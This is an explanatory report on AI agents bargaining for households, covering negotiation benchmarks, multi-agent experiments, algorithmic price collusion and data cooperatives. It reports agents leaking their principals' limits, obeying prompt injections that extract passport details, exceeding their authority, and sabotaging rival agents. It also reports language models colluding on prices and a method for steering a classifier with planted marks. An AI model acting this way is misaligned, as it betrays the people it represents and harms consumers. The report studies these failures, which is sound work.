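Good representation involves more than price, because an agent also holds private information and can bind its principal to a deal. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested whether agents handle that information and authority responsibly. The test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios about matters such as refunds, medical bills, rental deposits and second-hand sales. Each agent had a limit it must never go beyond and a range of offers for which it had to ask its principal first. Many also had documents that they could share only with permission.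 A scripted opponent tried seven tactics.

Liu counted a negotiation as faithful only if it ended correctly and the agent stayed within its limits, got any required approval before acting and revealed no secrets. Walking away counted as a correct ending if no acceptable deal existed. The share of negotiations that met this standard ranged from 6% to 75% across 17 models. A rule-based program that Liu wrote with knowledge of the test met it in 92% of negotiations, so it was possible to negotiate faithfully in most scenarios.

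Agents often got a deal but failed their principals in other ways. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. The most common problem was that agents told the other side their principal's limit. They did this in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, and nearly all the models revealed the limit more often than they broke it.

In one scenario, a customer was in dispute with a fictional broadband company called NetSpan Fiber. The company offered a $140 credit. The customer's agent, which used the model with the best overall score, asked for $165 but added that its client would file a formal complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. They settled on $145.

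Liu measured the harm done by such a remark by adding a sentence to the rule-based program's messages that revealed the limit. The program's share of the available gain fell from 70% to nothing, because the scripted opponent always offered exactly the limit and never moved from it. Liu notes that this opponent is harsher than current AI negotiators, which often fail to use such information. A company that bargains with thousands of customers has good reason to correct that weakness in its own agent.

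Two pressure tactics, false deadlines and invented legal caps, made almost no difference. *Prompt injection*, in which the other side hides an instruction to the agent inside a message, worked best on average. One message claimed that a compliance check required the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. Depending on the model, agents followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them.

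Institutions in the test could also call their offer final and falsely deny that anyone senior could review it. The agents still asked for a review in only 56% of these cases. A company would probably refuse a coalition's demands at first, so an agent that readily accepts a first refusal would represent a coalition poorly.

Agents also struggled when their instructions changed. Some principals tightened their limit partway through a negotiation, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. A coalition of ten thousand households would constantly face such changes, because people move house, lose jobs or decide they would rather pay more than switch supplier.

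The best current agents probably do better than these rates suggest. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, with at most 120 billion parameters, and turned off or limited their step-by-step reasoning. But Liu counted only explicit disclosures, and an agent can also reveal its limit through the pattern of its offers, for example by making smaller and smaller concessions as it nears £35.

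Liu tried simple fixes on one model, with limited success. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. A program designed to block unauthorised agreements stopped nearly all of them, but it did not prevent disclosures because it never read the agent's messages. The surest protection would be to withhold the limit from the negotiating agent and have a separate program accept or reject each offer.

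### What changes when agents work in groups

A coalition would involve many agents, and agents that bargain well individually may not do well as a group. In Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market with AI agents on both sides, leading models produced good results in ideal conditions but did worse as the market grew. They were open to manipulation and tended to favour fast offers over good ones, so a company that answered first could benefit even if a rival sent a cheaper offer a minute later.

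Groups of agents also make poor use of what their members know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents discussed two options, such as two properties, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and the facts that should have changed their minds were each known to only one agent. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

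Coalitions could easily face this problem. For example, most agents might have data showing that a rival network is £5 cheaper, while only one household's agent has a record of that network failing for a week last winter. If that agent doesn't share the record, or the others ignore it, thousands of households could switch to an unreliable network.

Groups of agents do better when the work divides into independent parts. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing findings on a forum. In the same parts of the code, they found flaws about as efficiently as agents working separately. Only 12 flaws turned up with both methods, so using both found more than either alone. Collecting tariffs and contract dates for a coalition would be similar, since one agent's mistake need not affect what another finds.

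Agents that share a model are also not fully independent of each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a computer game gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another, agents competing for a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. If most of a coalition's agents used the same model, a misleading message that fooled one would probably fool many of the others. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

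Conflicting instructions can do more damage. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon began sabotaging each other's work, for example by disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Agents in a coalition would at least know about one another and have agreed rules, even if the people they represented wanted different things.

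In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which users drew on shared resources. The group did worse when each user had a personal agent than when one agent served everyone. A likely reason is that an agent loyal to one user has little incentive to leave anything for the rest. Coalitions could face the same problem if each member's agent bargains over its share of the savings, since these are a shared resource until members agree how to divide them. The result is less relevant to a coalition's talks with a company, where members mostly want the same thing.

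Agents in a team can also leave problems for others to deal with. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) describes 12 simulated consulting and software tasks in which organisations of AI agents did better on business measures but worse on ethics. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that when teams acted less safely than a single agent on the same two kinds of work, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each agent did less because others were involved. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

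Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did. A coalition could similarly make one agent responsible for checking whether a proposed deal would harm any member, such as a disabled customer who relies on a landline that the new supplier doesn't offer. If no agent has that job, the deal may go unchecked even though every agent can object to it.

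### One shared negotiator or many personal ones?

These experiments support using a shared negotiator for talks with the company. It would give all members the same quality of representation, so nobody would pay more because they could afford only a weak model. The coalition could spend more than any single household on a strong model, well-written instructions and practice negotiations. One agent with all the relevant facts is also likely to choose better than a group of agents that each have only a few of them.

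The drawback of a shared negotiator is that a single mistake would affect every household. If one household's agent reveals that the household would pay £50, the company learns only about that household, whereas all ten thousand could lose their discount if a shared negotiator reveals the coalition's limit. Whose interests the negotiator served would also depend on who controlled it.

Project Swap suggests that personal agents should handle part of the negotiation, because its agents traded well but knew too little about the people they served. A personal agent that has managed someone's bills for a year should know much more than a coordinator could learn from a short questionnaire. It could tell the shared negotiator what the person generally wants, withhold the highest price they would accept, and then accept or reject any offer the negotiator brought back. The negotiator couldn't reveal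 limits it had never learned, although the company could estimate them by making several offers and counting how many households accepted each.

No published experiment appears to have tested this arrangement, or any other coalition of personal agents, against a company's agent with real money at stake. In Project Deal, agents bargained over real goods on behalf of real people, but they didn't form a coalition or face a company. The tests of agent groups mostly examined how agents dealt with one another, not with an outside seller that wanted the group to fail.

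A useful trial would randomly divide one supplier's customers into three groups. The first would pay the posted price, the second would each bargain through a personal agent, and the third would share a negotiator. Some of the third group would also agree in advance to leave together if the supplier refused, to show whether any gain came from better negotiating or from the threat to leave. Ofgem's switching trials randomised tens of thousands of energy customers with their suppliers' help, so a large trial is possible. It would probably need a regulator's backing, as those did, because a supplier has little reason to help its customers bargain down its prices.

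## What does collusion between pricing algorithms show?

In experiments, sellers' pricing programs have learned to keep prices high together without exchanging messages or signing contracts, even though each could have earned more for a while by undercutting the others. A coalition's members find this kind of restraint difficult. Buyers' agents probably can't hold prices down in the same way, because thousands of households lack most of the conditions that let a few sellers succeed. If the agents could, a coalition might not need deposits or binding promises.

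### How two programs learn to keep prices high

Suppose two companies supply broadband to the city's ten thousand households, and each line costs them £25 a month. Each company's program can charge £40 or £35. If both charge £40, they split the households equally and each makes a monthly profit of £75,000. If one cuts its price to £35, it gets 9,000 of the households and makes £90,000, leaving its rival with £15,000. If both charge £35, each makes £50,000. In any single month, a company makes more by charging £35 whatever its rival does, so competition should bring the price down to £35.

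The programs start with none of this knowledge. Researchers have mostly studied a method called *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation. Here, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous month. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes tries one at random. It then adjusts that price's score based on the profit it made and the highest score in the new situation, so the scores come to reflect profits in later months as well as the current one.

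While both programs set prices at random, neither can learn to cooperate, because a rival that acts randomly doesn't punish price cuts. As they experiment less, their reactions to each other become more regular. Both may then settle on a rule such as charging £40 after any month in which their prices matched and £35 otherwise. Under this rule, a program that cuts its price earns £90,000 that month and £50,000 the next, when both charge £35. Both then return to £40. The program has earned £140,000 over the two months instead of £150,000, so the score it gives to cutting falls and it stops trying it.

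Emilio Calvano and three other economists demonstrated this kind of learning in 2020. Their programs typically captured about 70% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits, as Nisan and Zerah (2026) report in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*. But they learned slowly. Each program had 15 possible prices and therefore 3,375 scores to work out, which took about a million rounds of pricing. At one price change an hour, that would take more than a century.

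### Petrol stations and language models

Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that something similar can happen in a real market, and much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports that Assad and colleagues found that margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had also adopted pricing software. When only one station adopted it, margins did not change significantly. If the software had simply been better at finding profitable prices, a station should have gained from using it alone. The rise took a couple of years, which fits with the programs learning.

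However, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that the researchers could not inspect the software. Drivers' bills also rose by much less than a third, because most of the price of petrol is tax and wholesale cost. Economists still disagree about how serious the threat is in other markets, according to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

Language models can collude without years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each model was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit, with no suggestion that it cooperate. It received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for its next turn.

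Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. With instructions that stressed profit, the firms together earned close to what a monopolist would. Adding a reminder that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices, but they were still well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also went back to earlier points in the games and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause of the high prices.

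Newer models still do this. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

### What the 2026 studies added

Frick tested a more modern learning method, which applies what it learns about one price to similar prices. It needed about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years of hourly pricing, instead of a million. Frick then forced one of the two programs to cut its price for a single round. In 36% of these tests the cut was unprofitable, because the other program punished it for one round before the two gradually raised their prices again.

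That figure alone does not measure collusion, because price cuts were also unprofitable in 41% of tests early in learning, when prices were still close to competitive. By the end, the programs were earning on average about 30% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Many of the high prices were not backed by effective punishment for price cuts, and the programs had not learned that they could gain a little by undercutting. Customers pay the same either way, but high prices should be easier to bring down if no punishment protects them.

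Nisan and Zerah proved that some learning programs cannot collude. These programs stop using a price if another would have earned more in almost every past round. In the broadband example, £35 would have earned more than £40 in every month, so such a program would stop charging £40. Nisan and Zerah showed that in the standard model of two competing sellers, both programs end up very close to the competitive price. Q-learning can still collude because it will accept a lower profit now for a higher one later.

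The same reasoning is discouraging for buyers. If a household's agent judges each purchase separately, it will buy broadband at £40 whenever the line is worth more than that to the household. To hold out for a lower price, it would have to value future savings, and even then it could do better by free-riding on other households that hold out.

Real sellers may use different AI models, which could make it harder for them to coordinate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in markets with four firms, using small, cheap models from four companies with their reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. The table shows some of the results. A score of 0% means the firms earned competitive profits, and 100% means they earned as much as a monopolist. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

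| Models setting the four prices | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT firms earned less than competitive profits because they charged so much that customers stopped buying, so a low score doesn't always mean a low price. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Firms in markets with one of each model earned close to competitive profits, but markets that combined Gemini and Claude showed more collusion than markets that used only one of the two. The average score was 31% across all the mixed markets and 40% when all four firms used the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

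Lee also found free-riding among the sellers. Gemini started with the highest price and helped keep prices high, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging a few cents less. In a boycott, the most committed households could likewise make most of the sacrifices.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of AI-run firms that chose how much of each product to sell. A written ban on collusion did not reliably reduce it. When a separate system monitored the market and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A coalition that only instructs its members' agents to stay loyal might likewise achieve little.

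### Why households are in a weaker position

In most of these experiments, two to four sellers meet repeatedly and see one another's prices. A household might choose a broadband contract only once a year, so its agent would need 50,000 years to get as much practice as Frick's programs had. An agent provider could solve this by pooling what its agents learn, since ten thousand households would produce 50,000 contracts in five years. But pooling would not give any single household a better reason to hold out.

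Punishing defectors is the bigger obstacle. When one of two sellers cuts its price, the other can respond by cutting its own, and most of the loss falls on the seller that cut first. If one household buys broadband during a boycott, the other 9,999 have no comparable response. They could all start buying again, but that would end the boycott and hurt everyone. They may not even find out about the purchase, because a household's contract, unlike a seller's price, is private.

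Coordination can also be unprofitable. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models acting as sellers colluded more when they could message one another, but often earned less when they did. Buyers' agents could similarly agree on a price so low that nobody sells to them.

### Experiments with programs that buy

The clearest evidence of collusion among buyers comes from auctions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. In theory, competition should push their bids close to 1. The average bid settled at 0.24 when the winner paid its own bid, but the programs bid competitively when the winner paid the losing bid.

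The algorithms had no memory of earlier bids, so they did not keep the price down by punishing higher bids. Suppose both are bidding 0.20 and one raises its bid to 0.40. It wins, but it soon learns that it could have won with 0.25, so it lowers its bid again. If the winner instead pays the losing bid, bidding 0.40 costs no more than bidding 0.25, so the algorithm does not learn to lower its bid.

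When the auctioneer told the programs the lowest bid that would have won, they became competitive again. Adding a third bidder raised prices but did not stop the collusion completely. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) warns that real bidders may behave differently, because the main systems for buying online advertising spread a fixed budget across many auctions.

Fish and colleagues ran a similar auction with two language models, and a few words in the instructions changed the result. Each bidder's average profit per auction was 11.5% of the item's value when the models were told that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when they were told that higher bids win more often. There were only 12 runs with each set of instructions, but the gap was large.

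These results apply best when buyers want the same scarce item, such as a flat to rent or a second-hand bicycle. Bidders can then lower the price by competing less with one another. Households buying broadband don't compete, because one household's connection doesn't stop another from getting one. To push the price down, they would have to threaten to go without or to switch to another supplier. No published experiment appears to show thousands of household agents learning to make such threats on their own.

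### Could agents act alike without agreeing?

Many households may use the same few AI models, and copies of a model can behave very similarly. In Lee's experiment, firms run by Gemini started with a price of 3.00 in all 220 cases, and firms run by Claude started with 2.50 in all 220 of theirs, though none of the firms had communicated. If half a city's households used one model, their agents might all make the same first offer or refuse the same price.

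In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) ask whether a shared model could align buyers' preferences without collusion. They leave the question open, but cite early evidence that AI agents' choices vary less than people's. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents in a mock online shop and found that the same products had very different market shares depending on the model. A household's choice of model may therefore affect both what it buys and how well its agent bargains.

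Agents that act alike could give buyers power if they shared a limit on what they would pay. In the earlier example of a seller with no costs and buyers whose valuations run from 0 to 1, the seller's best price was 0.5. If every agent refused to pay more than 0.3, the seller would do best to charge exactly 0.3. Its earnings would fall from 0.25 to 0.21, and the buyers' gain would almost double, from 0.125 to 0.245. Hadfield and Koh make the related point that systematic distortions in how AI agents choose can leave consumers better off, even after allowing for the agents' mistakes.

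But someone has to set that limit. If the seller kept its price at 0.5, a household that valued the product at 0.9 would want its agent to buy, and an agent loyal to that household would do so. A provider could impose the limit on all its users, in effect creating a coalition without asking them, but they might switch to an agent that would pay more.

Similar preferences among agents could also help sellers. If most agents prefer the same kettle, its manufacturer can raise the price with less risk of losing sales. A software update might switch them all to a rival's kettle, but buyers wouldn't necessarily get a better deal.

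### Could a large order break up seller collusion?

Buyers might still benefit by disrupting collusion among sellers. Gal (2023) observes in *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination* that models of algorithmic collusion assume that sales are small and frequent and that everyone can see the prices. A buying group could change both conditions by placing one large order through a private deal. The large order would give a seller more reason to undercut its rivals, who might not discover the discount in time to retaliate.

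In the example of the two broadband companies, each charges 5,000 households £40 a month and makes a monthly profit of £75,000. A coalition of 6,000 households, half from each company, offers to sign a one-year contract with company A at £35 a month. If company A accepts, it would make a monthly profit of £60,000 from the coalition and £30,000 from its other 2,000 customers, which is £15,000 more than before.

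Suppose company B finds out and cuts its price to £35 for everyone else, and company A matches it. Company A still earns £80,000 a month, because company B can't win back the coalition's members until their contracts end. The price for everyone else would have to fall below £32.50 before the deal left company A worse off. By contrast, a public price cut would have brought company A only one good month before company B responded.

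Gal's argument about size therefore holds up well in this example, as long as the members really are committed for a year. The argument about privacy is weaker. Company B would notice that it had lost 3,000 of its 5,000 customers, even if it didn't know why at first. Thousands of households would also have to learn the price before they could accept it, so the offer would be much harder to keep secret than a factory's steel contract. The economist George Stigler remarked in 1964 that nobody had found a way to advertise a price cut to many customers without rivals hearing about it.

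The recent experiments suggest that secrecy may not always matter. Once prices settled in Lee's markets, Claude and Gemini cut their own prices in response to a rival's new price cut only about one time in five. A seller facing such competitors could accept a large order with little risk of a price war. But these programs could only post prices, so no one has tested whether they would accept such an order. Gal also notes that private deals might need human involvement.

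There is little evidence from real markets. The drugstore chains that Ellison and Snyder studied got almost no discount on antibiotics whose patents had expired, but there may have been no collusion to break, so the result does not refute Gal. A coalition that sees a price of £40 faces the same uncertainty, because it can't easily tell whether the sellers are colluding or have high costs.

Gal also acknowledges that websites can block members' agents and that a large enough group could become a monopsony.

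### When platforms and sellers exploit the agents

Programs that learn can also target shopping agents. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated an online marketplace with one platform, six sellers and an AI shopping agent. The agent favoured products with high list positions, endorsement badges and persuasive descriptions. The platform learned how to rank products, while the sellers learned how persuasive to make their descriptions and how much to pay for a better position. The platform and sellers never communicated. Their collusion is called *vertical* because they were at different stages of the same sale, not competing with each other.

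Affonso measured consumers' gain as the quality of what they got minus the price, and compared it with their gain in a fair market where the platform ranked products by quality and sellers did not manipulate their descriptions.

| Who learned | Change in consumers' gain |
|---|---|
| Only the sellers | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Consumers lost more than twice the 17.4% they would have lost if the two effects had only added up. When the platform ranked products by quality, the better sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions, so the agent's susceptibility to persuasion did little harm. Once payments influenced the ranking, sellers of poor products could buy top positions, where persuasion worked best. In a further test with fixed rankings, the sellers' tactics still helped consumers when payments made up two-thirds of the ranking, but severely harmed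 them when payments alone decided it.

The simulated agent may have been easier to exploit than a real one. It was a fixed formula that couldn't learn from its mistakes, and it gave far more weight to a product's position in the list than to ordinary differences in quality and price. Affonso based that weighting on tests of real models, including one in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. Newer models may be less biased, and a provider could reduce the problem by shuffling the list before its agent reads it.

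Still, the result gives households another reason to use different agents, since the same sales tricks would probably work on every copy of an agent. An organised coalition could avoid the platform's ranking by asking suppliers for sealed offers and comparing them on price and terms, while agents that just happen to act alike would still choose from the platform's list.

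## What have data cooperatives and data strikes achieved?

Households also supply data about themselves, which companies want. Drivers, patients and writers have tried to bargain over data as groups, mostly without personal agents. Some of these groups have uncovered facts that no member could have found alone, and one helped get a law passed. The largest payments have gone to authors and publishers, who could sue for copyright infringement. No data cooperative appears to have made a large company pay its members more.

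### Why one person's data is worth so little

A household can stop paying its broadband company, but it can't take back data the company has already copied. Copying costs almost nothing, so once several people can sell the same information, they undercut one another until the price is close to zero. One person's data is also easy to replace, because a company that wants to know how people use broadband in the evening can learn it from the neighbours.

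Errors in a statistical estimate typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. At that rate, if a company's forecasting errors would cost it £10 million a year with one customer's records, they would cost £100,000 a year with records from 10,000 customers.

| Customers who withdraw their data | Extra cost to the company per year | Extra cost per person who withdraws |
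|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5 | £5.00 |
| 1,000 | £5,409 | £5.41 |
| 5,000 | £41,421 | £8.28 |
| 9,000 | £216,228 | £24.03 |

Pooling raises the price here because each extra person adds less than the one before, which is also why it helped the two buyers whose seller had rising costs. But the sums stay small. If half the customers withdrew together, the company would pay at most about £8 a year to get each of them back, and less if it could keep using old copies of their records or buy similar ones elsewhere.

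### The case for bargaining over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* argues that AI makes this old problem worse. Some producers of information have been able to earn a living because of copyright, secrecy, and the difficulty of extracting useful information from large numbers of documents. AI removes much of that difficulty, so more of the value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit the information, and writers and researchers have less reason to produce it.

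Vincent, Prewitt and Li want trusted representatives to hold information for large groups and release it on negotiated terms. These could cover payment, what the AI developer may build and what it must report back. They argue that making everything public wouldn't help, because the richest firms can do the most with public information.

Data cooperatives and data strikes draw on the idea of "data as labor", which Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and others set out in a 2018 article. People do part of the work behind AI products when they write, rate, label or drive. Companies obtain that work through billions of trades of data for services, each too small to haggle over. On this view, the obvious remedy is a union that bargains for many people at once.

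A data strike is only partly comparable to a labor strike, because an employer needs its workers every day, while a company can keep using data it has already collected. A data union can withhold only its members' future data, so it should be most effective with information that goes out of date quickly, such as news, traffic or prices.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li reject two alternatives to bargaining groups. They think regulation would be slow, hard to coordinate between countries and vulnerable to AI companies' political influence. They also doubt that freely available AI models would spread power, since the best models may stay private and profiting from any model takes capital. But their own plan also needs regulators, at least to promise that competition law won't punish the bargaining groups. Regulation also has a better record so far than they suggest, since drivers have made most of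 their progress through legislatures and courts.

Some legal scholars object to the whole approach. In *Thinking of data as an economic good* (2022), Purtova and van Maanen review the economics literature and conclude that governing data as an economic good leads only to the production of more data. For example, a cooperative that paid for location records would give its members a reason to record more of their movements, which would work against those who joined to protect their privacy.

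### How a data cooperative works

People who join a data cooperative usually get one vote each. They license their records to it for stated uses and can later withdraw them. Staff clean and combine the records, and universities or companies apply to use them. The cooperative negotiates the purpose, price and length of access, and the members or a board they elect approve the deal. Ideally the buyer analyses the records on the cooperative's own computers, because the cooperative can't be sure of getting back any copy it hands over. The cooperative uses the payment to cover its costs and either shares out or reinvests the rest.

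Payments to members can be disappointingly small. If a cooperative of 10,000 people earned £100,000 a year from selling access to their data and spent £70,000 of it on staff and computers, each member would receive £3 a year.

European law recognises data cooperatives. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing* explains that the Act, as first proposed, gave them a role in helping people "negotiate terms and conditions for data processing before they consent". But the Act doesn't oblige companies to negotiate with cooperatives, so they have less legal support than a recognised American trade union.

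MIDATA, which is Swiss and mainly holds health data, is among the best-known data cooperatives. Anyone can open an account, store encrypted records and decide which studies may use them. *Ethical sharing of health data in online platforms* reports that not even MIDATA's managers can read a person's records without permission. Account holders can also become members, who govern the cooperative through a general assembly and elect an ethics board to review researchers' requests.

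MIDATA, a Swiss data cooperative, was listed as active in June 2026 in Onlineinfo.ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft*. Figures for its membership and income are hard to find, but it never set out to win payments. MIDATA's *My Data* compares sharing data to giving blood, says that cooperatives like it work best without financial incentives, and promises to reinvest any profit. MIDATA shows that people can share sensitive records and still control them, but it provides little evidence about bargaining with a reluctant company, because it usually deals with researchers who want volunteers' consent.

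Driver's Seat, an American cooperative founded in 2019, tried to earn money from drivers' data. Its app told ride-hailing and delivery drivers how much they really made. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that drivers used the app free while the cooperative sold their combined data to local governments. The DRK Foundation, which funded the cooperative, says cities wanted the data for planning.

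By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat as having ten members, which may not include everyone who used the app. The entry gave its stage as "reflection and introspection", and its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. Later that year, *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (2024) placed it under the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a group of university researchers. The cooperative's plan to fund itself through data sales had apparently failed. Even if it had succeeded, the cooperative would have been selling to cities, which couldn't change what Uber paid.

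*Data Cooperatives* (2025) warns that as a cooperative grows, its members can lose touch with how it uses their data, and that keeping them informed costs money. READ-COOP, an AI cooperative that runs the Transkribus software for transcribing historical documents, has fairly committed members, but only about 25% attend its monthly meetings and 42% its annual one, according to *The artificial intelligence cooperative*.

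### Collective licences for writers and publishers

Writers and publishers are in a stronger position than drivers or patients because they can sue for copyright infringement. Licensing bodies that collect fees for photocopying have begun to extend their licences to AI. The Copyright Clearance Center in the United States added some AI uses to its annual licence for businesses in July 2024, and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency said in April 2025 that it was developing a licence for AI training.

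In September 2025, web companies including Reddit and Yahoo backed the RSL Collective, which aims to negotiate with AI developers the way royalty societies negotiate for musicians. When it launched, no large AI developer had agreed to pay through it.

The large payments have come by other routes, such as the deal News Corp signed on its own with OpenAI in May 2024. The *Wall Street Journal*, a News Corp paper, reported that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years. When the largest publishers make their own deals, the smaller ones are left with a coalition that lacks the members an AI developer would miss most.

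In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. Such a class action resembles a coalition that people belong to unless they opt out, and a court makes the result binding, so it avoids much of the difficulty of recruiting and keeping members. But this settlement covered past copying and set no price for future training.

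### What Uber drivers' pooled records revealed

The best demonstration of what pooled data can reveal comes from the 258 British Uber drivers whose falling pay was discussed earlier. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps app-based workers obtain their data. Data-protection law entitles people in Britain and the EU to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Each driver authorised the non-profit to request this copy from Uber, and a typical reply contained 40 to 45 files.

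The files didn't link each passenger's fare to the driver's pay, so the researchers had to match them by time. Fares were also missing for about a year from February 2022. The effort was worthwhile because drivers had no other way to learn what share of each fare Uber kept, and Uber barred them from asking passengers what they had paid.

Uber had said that its average share of fares remained stable at about 25%. The pooled records confirmed this, but they also showed that its median share had risen to 29% after it introduced its new pricing system in 2023. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares.

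An average can hide such a pattern. If Uber kept 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £50 fare, the average of the two percentages would be 25%, but Uber would have kept £21 of the £60 total, or 35%. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept for each hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70.

Among the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The study can't show that the pricing system caused the lower earnings, since passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. The volunteers may also have had more complaints about Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 British drivers. The finding about Uber's share of each fare is more reliable because it comes directly from the payment records.

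The study has supported a lawsuit but has not yet changed how Uber pays. ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025) reports that Worker Info Exchange sent Uber a formal letter in November 2025 demanding that it stop using AI to set pay. A claim covering about 241,000 drivers in the EU and Britain followed in an Amsterdam court, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. It seeks damages and an order to end the practice. Uber rejects the allegations and says it doesn't adjust offers to an individual driver's behaviour. Innsworth Capital, a commercial backer, is paying for the case (Litigation Finance Insider).

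Uber began showing drivers its average weekly share in December 2024, six months before the study came out. Pressure from drivers may have contributed, but a weekly average is the kind of figure that hid the pattern.

A smaller project in Colorado has a better claim to have changed the rules. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, worked with a local drivers' union to build a tool that collected records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers. The union had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some organisers blamed company lobbyists, who could quote internal data while the union had only anecdotes and screenshots. The 2024 bill passed, and organisers said FairFare had helped with its wording and passage.

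Under the new law, a ride-hailing company must show the driver what the passenger paid as soon as the trip ends, and show the passenger what the driver will get (CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare*). The evidence that FairFare mattered comes from the organisers, and the law does not require higher pay. Even so, evidence from very few people can persuade a legislature. Withdrawing data usually threatens a company only when a large share of the people who supply it take part, so 45 drivers could never have threatened Uber that way.

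### Strikes, and a small group that steers a model

In a *data strike*, people withhold or delete data to make a company's models worse. In the forecasting example, if 100 of the 10,000 customers went on strike, the company's costs would rise by about £500, or half a percent, which it might not notice. A company may also be able to undo a strike. When the programming site Stack Overflow agreed in May 2024 to supply its users' answers to OpenAI, some users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the protesters.

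A small group can do more by coordinating changes to its data, which researchers call *algorithmic collective action*. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of freelancers on a platform that uses a model to label their profiles. The participants add a distinctive mark to their profiles, such as an unusual dash, and arrange for those profiles to get a label they want, such as "highly qualified", so that the model learns to associate the mark with the label.

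Their theorem gives the group's minimum rate of success. If the platform's classifier is the best possible one for the data it receives, then

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × Δ × ξ.

Here α is the fraction of people who take part, and *S*(α) is the chance that a randomly chosen profile gets the desired label once someone adds the mark to it. ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary profiles that would carry the mark anyway. Δ (delta) measures how strongly the ordinary data favours a different label for marked profiles. It is the largest gap in probability between the most likely label and the desired one, so it can't exceed 1.

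The classifier gives a marked profile the label most common among similar marked profiles in its data. The group fails only where other people's marked profiles outweigh its own, and if the mark is rare, few other people's profiles have it.

If 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 freelancers participate, α is 1%. If the mark appears in 0.1% of ordinary profiles and Δ takes its worst value of 1, the formula gives a success rate of at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or 90.1%. The table shows the guarantee for other cases.

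| Share of people who take part | Mark appears in 0.1% of ordinary profiles | Mark appears in 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.5% | 80.1% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 99.0% |

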